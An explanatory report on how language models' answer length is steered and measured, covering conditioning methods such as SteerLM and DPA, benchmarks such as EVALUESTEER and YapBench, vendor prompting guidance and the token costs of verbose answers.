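Users who want short answers can choose a model that writes them, but a single model could also serve both them and users who want detail. Users can state their preference as a number or in words, or a system can infer it from their earlier choices. Either way, the model has to change the length of its answers without losing important content.

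### Conditioning on a verbosity value

SteerLM, an alternative to RLHF, makes verbosity an input to the model. As *HelpSteer* (2023) describes it, developers train one model to predict ratings such as helpfulness and verbosity, and use it to rate a large set of answers. They then fine-tune a language model on those answers, with the ratings attached to the prompts. If *a* is the list of ratings, the objective is

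$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,a)}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid x,a)\big]$$

A 50-word answer might appear in training with a verbosity rating of 1, and a 350-word answer with a rating of 4. The model learns what answers with each rating look like, so a user who asks for a verbosity of 1 should get a similarly short answer.

Nothing in this objective checks that new answers match the requested ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) introduces SteerLM 2.0 to fix this. Its target is the distribution that Bayes' rule gives:

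$$P(y\mid x,a)\;\propto\;P(y\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,y)$$

SteerLM 2.0 trains a model towards a target distribution that weights each answer by the probability that an ordinary model would write it, multiplied by the probability that it has the requested ratings. Suppose an ordinary model writes a long answer 80% of the time and a short one 20% of the time, and the requested verbosity rating is 1. If the long answer has a 5% chance of that rating and the short answer has a 90% chance, their weights are 0.04 and 0.18. A model that matches the target will then write the short answer about 82% of the time. To train the model towards this target, SteerLM 2.0 samples several answers from the original SteerLM model.

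Users can also ask for combinations of scores that no response can have. In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. If no very short summary is that helpful, SteerLM may behave unpredictably.

Their own method, Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), asks for a trade-off instead of target values. A reward model scores each answer for helpfulness and verbosity, and the user supplies a direction *v*, a pair of numbers whose squares add up to 1. The reward is

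$$R(x,v,y)=v_1\,r_{\text{help}}(x,y)+v_2\,r_{\text{verb}}(x,y)$$

and training maximises its average over many prompts and directions. Take a long answer that scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity, and a short one that scores 62 and 40:

| Direction | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨1, 0⟩, helpfulness only | 70 | 62 |
| ⟨0.8, −0.6⟩, less verbosity | 20 | 25.6 |
| ⟨0.8, 0.6⟩, more verbosity | 92 | 73.6 |

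In each round of training, the policy receives a prompt with a random direction and writes several answers. The developers keep the answer with the highest reward for that direction and fine-tune the policy on it. After training, the user's direction goes into the system prompt as numbers. In experiments with Mistral-7B, Wang and colleagues report that DPA effectively controlled the trade-off between helpfulness and verbosity and performed competitively with DPO.

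A direction sets how many points of helpfulness it takes to offset one point of verbosity. In the example, the short answer scores higher whenever that number is above 0.4. The same direction can produce a long tutorial and a short factual reply, because extra detail adds more helpfulness to the tutorial. But users can't use it to ask for about 150 words, and few people could say whether −0.6 or −0.4 describes their taste.

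### Merging separately trained models

Developers can also train one policy for each objective and combine the policies' weights when a user states a preference. Rewarded Soups and Personalized Soups both do this. Wang and colleagues summarise the approach in two steps:

$$\theta_i=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_i(x,y)\big],\qquad \theta_{\text{user}}=\sum_i v_i\,\theta_i$$

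If a weight is 0.20 in a policy trained for concise answers and 0.50 in one trained for detailed answers, that weight could be 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.29 in a model for a user who wants mostly concise answers. Applying the same calculation to every weight in the network produces a single model that needs no further training.

Merging requires less training when there are many preferences. With five features and two options for each, a developer trains 10 policies instead of one for each of the 32 combinations. But the developer has to store all 10 policies and compute a new mixture for each new combination of preferences, while DPA needs only one model.

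Mixing the weights also doesn't guarantee a particular answer length. A network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights, so a 70/30 mixture won't necessarily produce answers 70% of the way to the concise policy's length. Developers have to measure answer length at several settings.

*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) mixes separate helpfulness and verbosity directions in a model's weights and tests the mixed models in two ways. The first test checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer in held-out pairs. In the second, the model writes answers, and a public reward model scores them for helpfulness and verbosity. The second test is closer to what a user would see, since a model can rank existing answers correctly and still write answers of the wrong length. Neither test includes users'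 judgments of whether they got the length they wanted.

### Inferring a taste from a few choices

Many users will never set a verbosity value, so some methods try to infer one. Variational Preference Learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues introduced in 2024, describes each user with a hidden variable *z*, a short list of numbers. An encoder reads some of the user's past choices *D* and outputs a probability distribution *q* over *z*. The reward model then scores answers given both the prompt and *z*. Training maximises

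$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D)}\Big[\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards values of *z* that explain the user's choices. The second keeps the estimate close to *p*(*z*), the general distribution of users, unless the choices support moving away from it. This lets one reward model score the long answer higher for one user and lower for another. The experiments with language models used simulated users who cared about qualities such as honesty or helpfulness, so they don't show how well the method recovers a user's length preference.

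A rough calculation shows how hard that could be. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, users' weights on length had a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Before seeing any choices, a system's best guess for a new user is therefore 0.39, give or take 0.30. Suppose the user then compares *n* pairs of equally good answers that differ in length by one standard deviation. Each choice adds about 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 units of information, so the uncertainty falls to roughly

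$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1/0.30^2+0.24\,n}}$$

After a user has made 10 choices between answers, the uncertainty about their length preference is still about 0.27. The system needs about 46 choices to learn as much from them as it did from the population average. Pairs with larger differences in length help more, and ten choices between answers two standard deviations apart in length would reduce the uncertainty to about 0.23. Real pairs also differ in content, which makes the length preference harder to estimate.

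Simulated users can make the problem look much easier than it is. If half of them choose the short answer 90% of the time and the other half choose the long one 90% of the time, the majority of three choices identifies a user's type 97% of the time. Real preferences are less distinct, and personal information barely improved predictions in the PRISM data described earlier.

### Adjusting each token during generation

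A user can simply ask for a concise answer, but the model may respond only slightly to the request. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, strengthen the effect without training the model. For each token, the model computes its probabilities with the user's instruction, π<sub>1</sub>, and without it, π<sub>base</sub>. Amulet then repeatedly pushes the probabilities further in the direction that the instruction moved them. At step *t*, the value of a token *a* is

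$$u_t(a)=\alpha\big(\log\pi_t(a)-\log\pi_{\text{base}}(a)\big)$$

The objective adds up these values and includes two KL penalties, one for moving away from π<sub>1</sub> and one for changing too much in a single step. It has an exact solution, so each step requires only a formula:

$$\log\pi_{t+1}(a)=\frac{\log\pi_t(a)+\eta\,\big(u_1(a)+\dots+u_t(a)\big)+t\eta\lambda\,\log\pi_1(a)}{1+t\eta\lambda}+\text{constant}$$

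Here λ is the strength of the first penalty, η is the learning rate, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues set α = 2, λ = 2, and η = 10.

Suppose the model can either end the answer or add another paragraph, and its probability of ending is 10% by default and 20% if the user has asked for brevity. With these settings, the first update raises the 20% to about 35%, and the second raises it to about 45%. By the 60th policy in the sequence, it is about 91%. This stronger response to the instruction helps if the model was underreacting, but it could also cut off a paragraph that the user needed. In the paper's tests, most runs performed best with 40 to 80 iterations and got worse with more.

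The main results are scores from a reward model's instruction-following scale, averaged over four sets of questions. Higher is better.

| Model | Concise: no instruction | Concise: instruction only | Concise: Amulet | Verbose: no instruction | Verbose: instruction only | Verbose: Amulet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
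| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

Amulet clearly improved scores for concise answers in all four models, but it substantially improved scores for verbose answers only in Llama 3.1. Linear Alignment, an earlier method that adjusts each token's probabilities once, did about as well as Amulet on concise answers from Mistral and Qwen2 (0.52 and 0.55).

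These scores don't measure how many words Amulet removed or whether the shorter answers were still complete. Amulet beat its rivals more often for concise answers than for verbose ones when the reward model was the judge, but less often when GPT-4o was. A judge that favours longer answers could produce this reversal, although the two judges also measure different things. Even with GPT-4o as the judge, Amulet won 61.7% of the comparisons with Linear Alignment for concise answers.

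### Explicit length limits

A word limit is easier to test than a request for brevity, because a program can count the words. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) added limits to the prompts of two standard benchmarks and counted any answer over the limit as a loss. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit almost half the time.

One way to train models to follow length limits is to add limits to the prompts of existing preference pairs. Suppose annotators preferred a 200-word answer to an 80-word one. If the new prompt asks for at most 100 words, the 80-word answer becomes the preferred one. If the limit is 250 words, the original label stands. Because the same two answers are ranked in opposite orders under different limits, the model has to use the limit to tell which answer is preferred. Models trained with DPO on these pairs broke the limits much less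 often.

This approach avoids having to infer what the user wants, but most people don't know in advance how many words an answer needs, and a limit shows only the most they will accept. Training on these limits can also teach a model to misjudge quality, as Cai and colleagues found with reward models, because the label favours the answer within the limit even if it is worse in every other way.

### Whether reward models follow a user's profile

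A system that trains or selects responses for individual users needs a reward model or AI judge that can apply each user's preferences. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with 288 simulated users. Each user has one of 18 sets of answers from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs, and one of 16 style profiles. A style profile states whether the user wants verbose or concise responses, difficult or easy language, a confident or tentative tone, and a warm or cold one.

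GPT-4o wrote two replies reflecting opposite values to each of 24 questions, such as "Should I believe in God?", then rewrote them in different styles. Verbose versions averaged 218 words and concise ones 49. The researchers built six kinds of pairs from these replies, for a total of 165,888 comparisons. In four kinds, the replies expressed different values, and the correct choice was the reply that matched the user's values. In the other two, only the style differed, and the correct choice was the reply in the user's preferred style.

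Four AI judges and two trained reward models chose between the replies, given different amounts of information about the user. The best accuracy was about 75% with a full profile, which contained about 200 statements of the user's values and four of their style preferences. When given only the value and style statements relevant to the question, the best models exceeded 99% accuracy.

The gap suggests that the models could follow a preference but struggled to find the relevant one in a long profile. However, the researchers kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 had chosen perfectly when given the relevant information, which partly explains scores near 100% in that condition. Deliberate reasoning helped some judges. The table shows accuracy on the benchmark's verbosity pairs.

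| Information about the user | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning first | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style preferences only | 60.6% | 60.5% | 62.5% | 55.3% |
| Values and style, no priority | 66.4% | 70.8% | 70.6% | 61.3% |
| Values and style, values first | 67.3% | 73.5% | 71.1% | 59.6% |
| Values and style, style first | 63.7% | 61.6% | 68.4% | 62.8% |

The figures in the top row are better than they look, because a judge given only the user's style has no information about the user's values. If values determine which reply the user prefers in the four kinds of pair where the replies differ in values, a judge that followed style perfectly would score only about 67%. Gemini's 62.5% is fairly close to that.

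Ghate and colleagues also tested what the models preferred without any profile. Five of the six favoured verbose replies, while Gemini 2.5 Flash significantly favoured concise ones. The verbose versions contained extra examples and background, so the test didn't isolate length. Still, these default preferences mean that users who want short answers often start at a disadvantage.

Even a small disadvantage in reward can cancel out personalisation. Suppose a reward model gives a short answer 0.5 points for matching the user's stated preference, but gives a long answer 0.6 points for its length. The short answer is 0.1 points behind, so with β = 0.05, a policy that initially writes each answer half the time will end up writing the short one only about 12% of the time. If the length bonus were 0.4 points, the policy would write the short answer about 88% of the time, even though the bonus for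 matching the user's preference is the same.

### When style and values conflict

In some pairs, one reply matched the user's values but had the wrong style, and the other had the right style but the wrong values. When the prompt didn't say which mattered more, all six models chose the reply with the right style more often, by an average of 32.8 percentage points. The gap reached 46.6 points for Skywork's Qwen-based reward model.

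The models still favoured style when the researchers gave them four statements of each kind, with at least one relevant value among them. The preference is therefore probably not only due to four style statements being easier to use than 200 value statements. Style may also be easier to check, since anyone can see that a 49-word reply is shorter than a 218-word one, while values may appear only in an example or in the choice of emphasis.

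For a user who asked for concise answers, such a judge could prefer a short reply that conflicts with their beliefs over a longer one that fits them. Whether that is wrong depends on the user. When no priority is stated, the benchmark favors the reply that matches the user's values, but some users might rather read a reply from another point of view than one that is four paragraphs longer. The simulated profiles can't show which real users would choose.

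### Simulated users and real habits

These users are also more consistent than real people. In EVALUESTEER, a user who wants concise answers wants them for every question, and the tests of Amulet apply one instruction to a whole dataset. A method can therefore do well by making every answer shorter or every answer longer. But the studies of readers described earlier found that the right length depends on the task. *Why Bother Me Again?* reviews an experiment with a working voice assistant in which shorter replies seemed about as helpful as longer ones for most queries, and at least as efficient. For timers and reminders, however, bare confirmations felt the least helpful.

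With simulated users, researchers know what each user wants, so they can label each choice right or wrong. Real preference data rarely contain such labels. Researchers can also vary length and values independently. Success with simulated users shows that a method can follow a simple, consistent preference, but not that it can discover or satisfy a real person's changing preferences.

The benchmark in *Why Bother Me Again?*, from October 2026, tries to make simulated users more realistic. It simulates four people, based on characters from two television comedies, who use a personal assistant for four months. Each has 14 preferences about how the assistant should behave, and a preference can differ between work and personal life. Five of each user's preferences change during the experiment. The users never name the setting they want, so the assistant has to learn their preferences from their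 reactions to its behaviour.

For verbosity there are two settings. A terse reply gives the answer in its first sentence, adds at most one supporting point and has no closing summary. A detailed reply adds at least two kinds of support, such as background and a caveat. Without any memory of the user, the four models tested usually chose the detailed setting:

| Model | Chose "detailed" without memory |
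|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24 of 24 |
| HY4-Preview | 23 of 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15 of 24 |

Memory helped only modestly. Across all 14 preferences, assistants without memory chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choices. Three systems that searched past conversations for relevant passages scored about 50%. A system that kept its notes in one file, which the assistant read in full every time, reached 59.2%.

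The search-based systems mostly retrieved past events rather than how the user wanted the assistant to behave. Only 7 of their 334 sampled cases contained a preference that applied to the decision, compared with 60 of 111 for the file. In two cases the researchers examined closely, the systems had stored the user's objection but failed to retrieve it. A search for passages similar to a new question about a purchase may well miss an old complaint about long replies, because their topics differ.

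When a user wanted different settings at work and at home, the assistant with the file got both right 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% without memory, although that difference could be chance. In 26.9% of these cases, it applied the setting from one context to both. For example, an assistant that learns someone wants terse replies at work might also give terse replies to questions about a holiday. The file did help when preferences changed, with the assistant choosing correctly both before and after the change in 25.4% of cases, compared with 11.2% without memory.

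### When the model knows the preference but still writes too much

In another condition, the researchers told the assistants which setting the user wanted. The assistants then selected it nearly every time, but selecting "terse" did not reliably produce a terse reply. When the assistant had correctly selected "terse", an AI judge rated only 50% of the replies as following it well. Terse was one of the five hardest settings, across which replies passed 60% of the time, compared with 95% for the other 25.

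In one case, a simulated user asked Qwen3.8-27B about the rules for buying equipment that costs more than $600. The assistant had its file of notes, selected the terse setting and planned a compact reply with at most one supporting note. But its reply explained when the rules were issued and whom they covered, listed six steps and warned about a common mistake. The user replied that this was "a lot of words for a simple policy."

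The pass rate depends on a strict definition, under which a reply with two useful caveats would fail even if a real reader who likes short answers would have wanted both. Gemini 3.8 Flash both played the users and judged the replies, although a second judge from another developer gave broadly similar ratings in a sample. The result still separates two problems that a low satisfaction score would combine. Better memory can give an assistant a record of a user's preference for short answers, but the assistant also needs training to be able to write them.

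## Default length and length settings in deployed assistants

At ChatGPT's launch in November, OpenAI (2022) warned that the model was "often excessively verbose". It attributed this to trainers, who preferred longer answers "that look more comprehensive" when ranking them for the reward model, and to over-optimisation against that model, a known problem that also occurred in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation experiments. The word "look" suggests that OpenAI considered the trainers' preference at least partly a false signal. But it published no measurements with the statement, so outsiders can't tell how much of the length came from each cause.

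The same list of limitations mentions that the model usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant, when ideally it would have asked.

### Answers to questions that need only a few words

In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested how much longer later models' answers are than necessary. They built YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts that need only a very short answer, and wrote the shortest answer to each that they considered correct, clear and sufficient.

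| Category | Prompts | Example | Minimal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty or unclear input | 60 | ":):):)" | "Could you clarify your question?" |
| Single facts | 126 | "Who wrote 1984?" | "George Orwell" |
| One-line code or commands | 118 | "Count lines in file.txt using wc" | `wc -l file.txt` |

If a model's answer has *L* characters and the minimal answer has *B*, the excess-length score is

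$$\max(0,\;L-B)$$

"George Orwell" has 13 characters and "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25, so the full sentence scores 12. The count excludes formatting symbols and any hidden reasoning that the provider reports separately. Borisov and colleagues use a model's median score in each of the three categories to limit the influence of a few very long answers. They then average the three medians to get the model's overall index.

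The index was measured for 62 models without a system prompt, and again for 14 of them with reasoning switched on, giving 76 entries. It ranges from 23 to 1,427 characters. A mid-ranked model writes about 270 characters too many, or roughly 45 words.

| Model | Overall index | Unclear input | Single facts | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
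| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 98 | 27 | 263 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 273 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 167 | 58 | 49 | 396 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 284 | 130 | 442 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 540 | 391 | 196 | 1,033 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |

Few models are equally wordy on every kind of prompt. GPT-5 adds almost nothing when it answers a factual question but adds a paragraph when a message is unclear, while Grok 4.1 Fast does the opposite. GPT-4o is brief except when someone asks for a command, which it tends to surround with explanation. Given only the prompt "42", Gemini 3 Flash listed the number's role in a Douglas Adams novel, the atomic number of molybdenum, Jackie Robinson's shirt number and the character code for an asterisk before asking what the user meant. In 2022, OpenAI described this habit of guessing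 what the user means.

The shortest answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model from the same series as the one OpenAI had called verbose. Later updates may have made the series more concise, or the verbosity may have appeared mainly in longer answers than these. Either way, RLHF doesn't inevitably produce very long answers.

Newer models had slightly higher indexes on average, but the correlation was only 0.21 among the 57 models with a known release date, which could easily be chance. Between OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.2, the median excess fell from 616 characters to 21 on one-line code but rose from 79 to 190 on unclear input.

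YapBench also provides some evidence on whether hidden reasoning lengthens the visible answer, which the GRPO studies could not show. Turning reasoning on changed the index by less than 10% in ten of the 14 pairs. In the two largest exceptions, the index fell from 426 to 215 for DeepSeek V3.2 and rose from 267 to 800 for Qwen-Plus. The questions were easy and may have prompted little reasoning, so the result may not hold for harder ones.

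### What YapBench can't settle

YapBench assumes that the shortest sufficient answer is the best one. Borisov and colleagues chose the minimal answers by internal review and dropped or rewrote prompts on which they kept disagreeing, but they did not ask users which answers they preferred. The assumption is hard to dispute when the question is who wrote *1984*, but it is less safe when the question is which desert is the largest in the world. The answer is Antarctica, and Gemini 3 Pro added that a desert is defined by low precipitation, not heat. Without that explanation, a reader who expected the Sahara might have thought the answer was wrong. Gemini also listed the top three deserts, which is harder to defend, but the score treats both additions as waste.

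The score also can't detect an answer that is too short. It never falls below zero, and Borisov and colleagues did not check whether answers were correct, because they considered the tasks trivial for current models. A model that replied "OK." to every prompt would get a perfect index. They plan to add prompts where detail is useful, so that the benchmark doesn't reward this kind of brevity.

For now, a low index shows only that a model can be brief when brevity is plainly appropriate. Someone asking for a tutorial, a diagnosis or a difficult letter may want several hundred words, and the model with the lowest index could handle these requests worse than any other. The tests also accessed each model through an API without a system prompt, so a consumer app built on the same model may write longer or shorter answers.

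### OpenAI's policy and settings

OpenAI calls the Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior" (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The first version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* by the blogger thezvi, included the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits." Thoroughness and efficiency often conflict, so a user who wants depth and a user who wants a quick answer could both appeal to this default.

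Developers who build on OpenAI's GPT-5 models have a more specific control, a verbosity setting that can be low, medium (the default) or high. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes the setting as a hint to the model to be more or less expansive, with low giving terse replies. The setting does not limit length, so a developer who wants a certain length has to ask for it in the prompt, and can also cap the number of output tokens. In one example, OpenAI requests a summary of about 80 words and sets the cap at 120 tokens. There is no setting for a minimum length.

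The verbosity setting may have less effect than its labels suggest. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a developer complains that low gave the same results as medium when reasoning was off. According to the thread, the model receives the setting as a line of text giving the desired "oververbosity" on a scale from 1 to 10, where low is 1, medium is 2 and high is 5. If so, switching from medium to low lowers the requested level by only one point. But the figures come from a forum user, not OpenAI, and concern a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

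OpenAI recommends controlling the style of its newer models through the prompt. *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra "tends toward detailed, formatted responses", with lists and tables that make answers easy to scan. It gives developers a sample instruction that asks for clear, concise paragraphs, the main point early and only as much detail as the reader needs. The guide also reports that Astra did better than earlier models in several evaluations while using substantially fewer output tokens. A model can use fewer output tokens overall while writing more to the user, because the total also includes hidden reasoning and the steps of long tasks.

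ChatGPT's answers now vary in format as well as length. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), since 7 October 2026 GPT-6 can combine text with diagrams, comparisons and working tools such as calculators, and it chooses among them automatically. It can also start answering while it is still thinking and add further findings afterwards. A bill splitter may replace three paragraphs of arithmetic, so word count is a poorer measure than it used to be of how much effort an answer demands. When an answer arrives in instalments, it is also harder for readers to know when they have reached the end.

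### Anthropic's guidance

Anthropic also tells developers to set length through the prompt. Its *Prompting best practices* describes the company's latest models as generally more concise than their predecessors, so much so that they may skip summarizing their work unless asked. It also lists exceptions, which vary by model.

According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, the model's default answers are longer than those of earlier Opus models, as are the reports and other documents it writes to disk. Lowering the effort setting doesn't reliably shorten its responses, because effort controls how much the model thinks, not how much it writes to the user. Anthropic reports that a short instruction does reduce length. Its sample instruction asks for brief caveats, and for a high-level summary unless the user specifically requests an in-depth explanation. If the system prompt is long, Anthropic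 suggests repeating the request near the end.

The extra length can also affect safety. In the Opus 5 system card, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic notes that the model's replies in some conversations about harm reduction are longer and more detailed than is desirable. The additional detail might help someone do something dangerous, so an answer can be too long even if the person asking wants all of it.

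Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the model gives users fewer progress updates during long tasks than Fable 5 did, so an agent can go quiet for minutes. It also uses fewer headings, lists and bold passages. The guide tells developers to delete old instructions that limited updates or formatting, since those were written for models that produced too much of both. A brevity instruction can therefore become unnecessary when a developer switches models. Fable 5.1's prose is also sometimes denser, with longer sentences and fewer paragraph breaks, which could make even a short answer slow to read. Its successor, Fable 5.2, still sometimes writes few updates.

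Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 adjusts the length of its answers to the complexity of the task instead of keeping to a fixed verbosity. This allows for differences between tasks but not between users.

The guides for GPT-6 and Opus 5 give no figures for response length. "Longer than prior models" could mean 10% longer or twice as long, so developers have to measure the difference on their own prompts. Developers who ask for brevity also need to check accuracy, because concise prompts made most of the models in Le Jeune and colleagues' tests worse at resisting misinformation.

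### Complaints about wordy answers

OpenAI shortened ChatGPT's default answers in March 2026, when GPT-5.3 Instant replaced GPT-5.2 Instant. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that the company was responding to users' complaints and that not everyone would be happy with the result.

The episode is evidence that some users were dissatisfied, but not of how many. People who find an answer too long are more likely to post about it than people who find it about right. A complaint about length may also be partly about something else, such as tone. The comparisons described earlier, in which most people chose the longer of two answers somewhat more often, are better evidence about typical preferences, but they don't show that the complaints are mistaken. A person can prefer the fuller answer in a side-by-side comparison and still tire of reading answers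 like it all day, and comparisons of single answers would not capture this.

### What extra words cost

Developers pay for each token a model writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a price of $50 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform* page lists $40 for Claude Fable 5.2. The 350-word answer in the first section is about 400 tokens longer than the 50-word one, so it costs about 2 cents more with Astra and 1.6 cents more with Fable 5.2. A developer who serves a million such answers a month would pay $20,000 more with Astra or $16,000 more with Fable 5.2.

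The extra text can cost money again later in the conversation, because the model normally receives its earlier answers as input with each new message. At Astra's full input price, those 400 tokens add another 0.4 cents per message. Discounts for repeated input can greatly reduce this cost. Stored input for Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens, so 400 tokens add less than a hundredth of a cent.

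Borisov and colleagues estimated the cost of excess length on YapBench at 31 December 2025 prices. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest cost, at $2.71 per 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 had the third-lowest index but the ninth-highest cost ($1.39) because its tokens were expensive, while GLM-4.5, the wordiest model, was not among the ten costliest. A developer may therefore save more by choosing a cheaper model than by choosing a terser one.

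Per-token pricing gives AI companies some incentive to let answers run long, since longer answers earn them more. Competition works against this, because developers can compare what a finished task costs. OpenAI advertises that Astra's estimated cost per task is lower than that of earlier models despite its higher price per token. In a chat app with free users and flat monthly subscriptions, the company pays for the extra words. Mueller pointed out that shorter answers would save OpenAI money on running its models, so a company may also have a financial reason to make answers shorter than some users would like.
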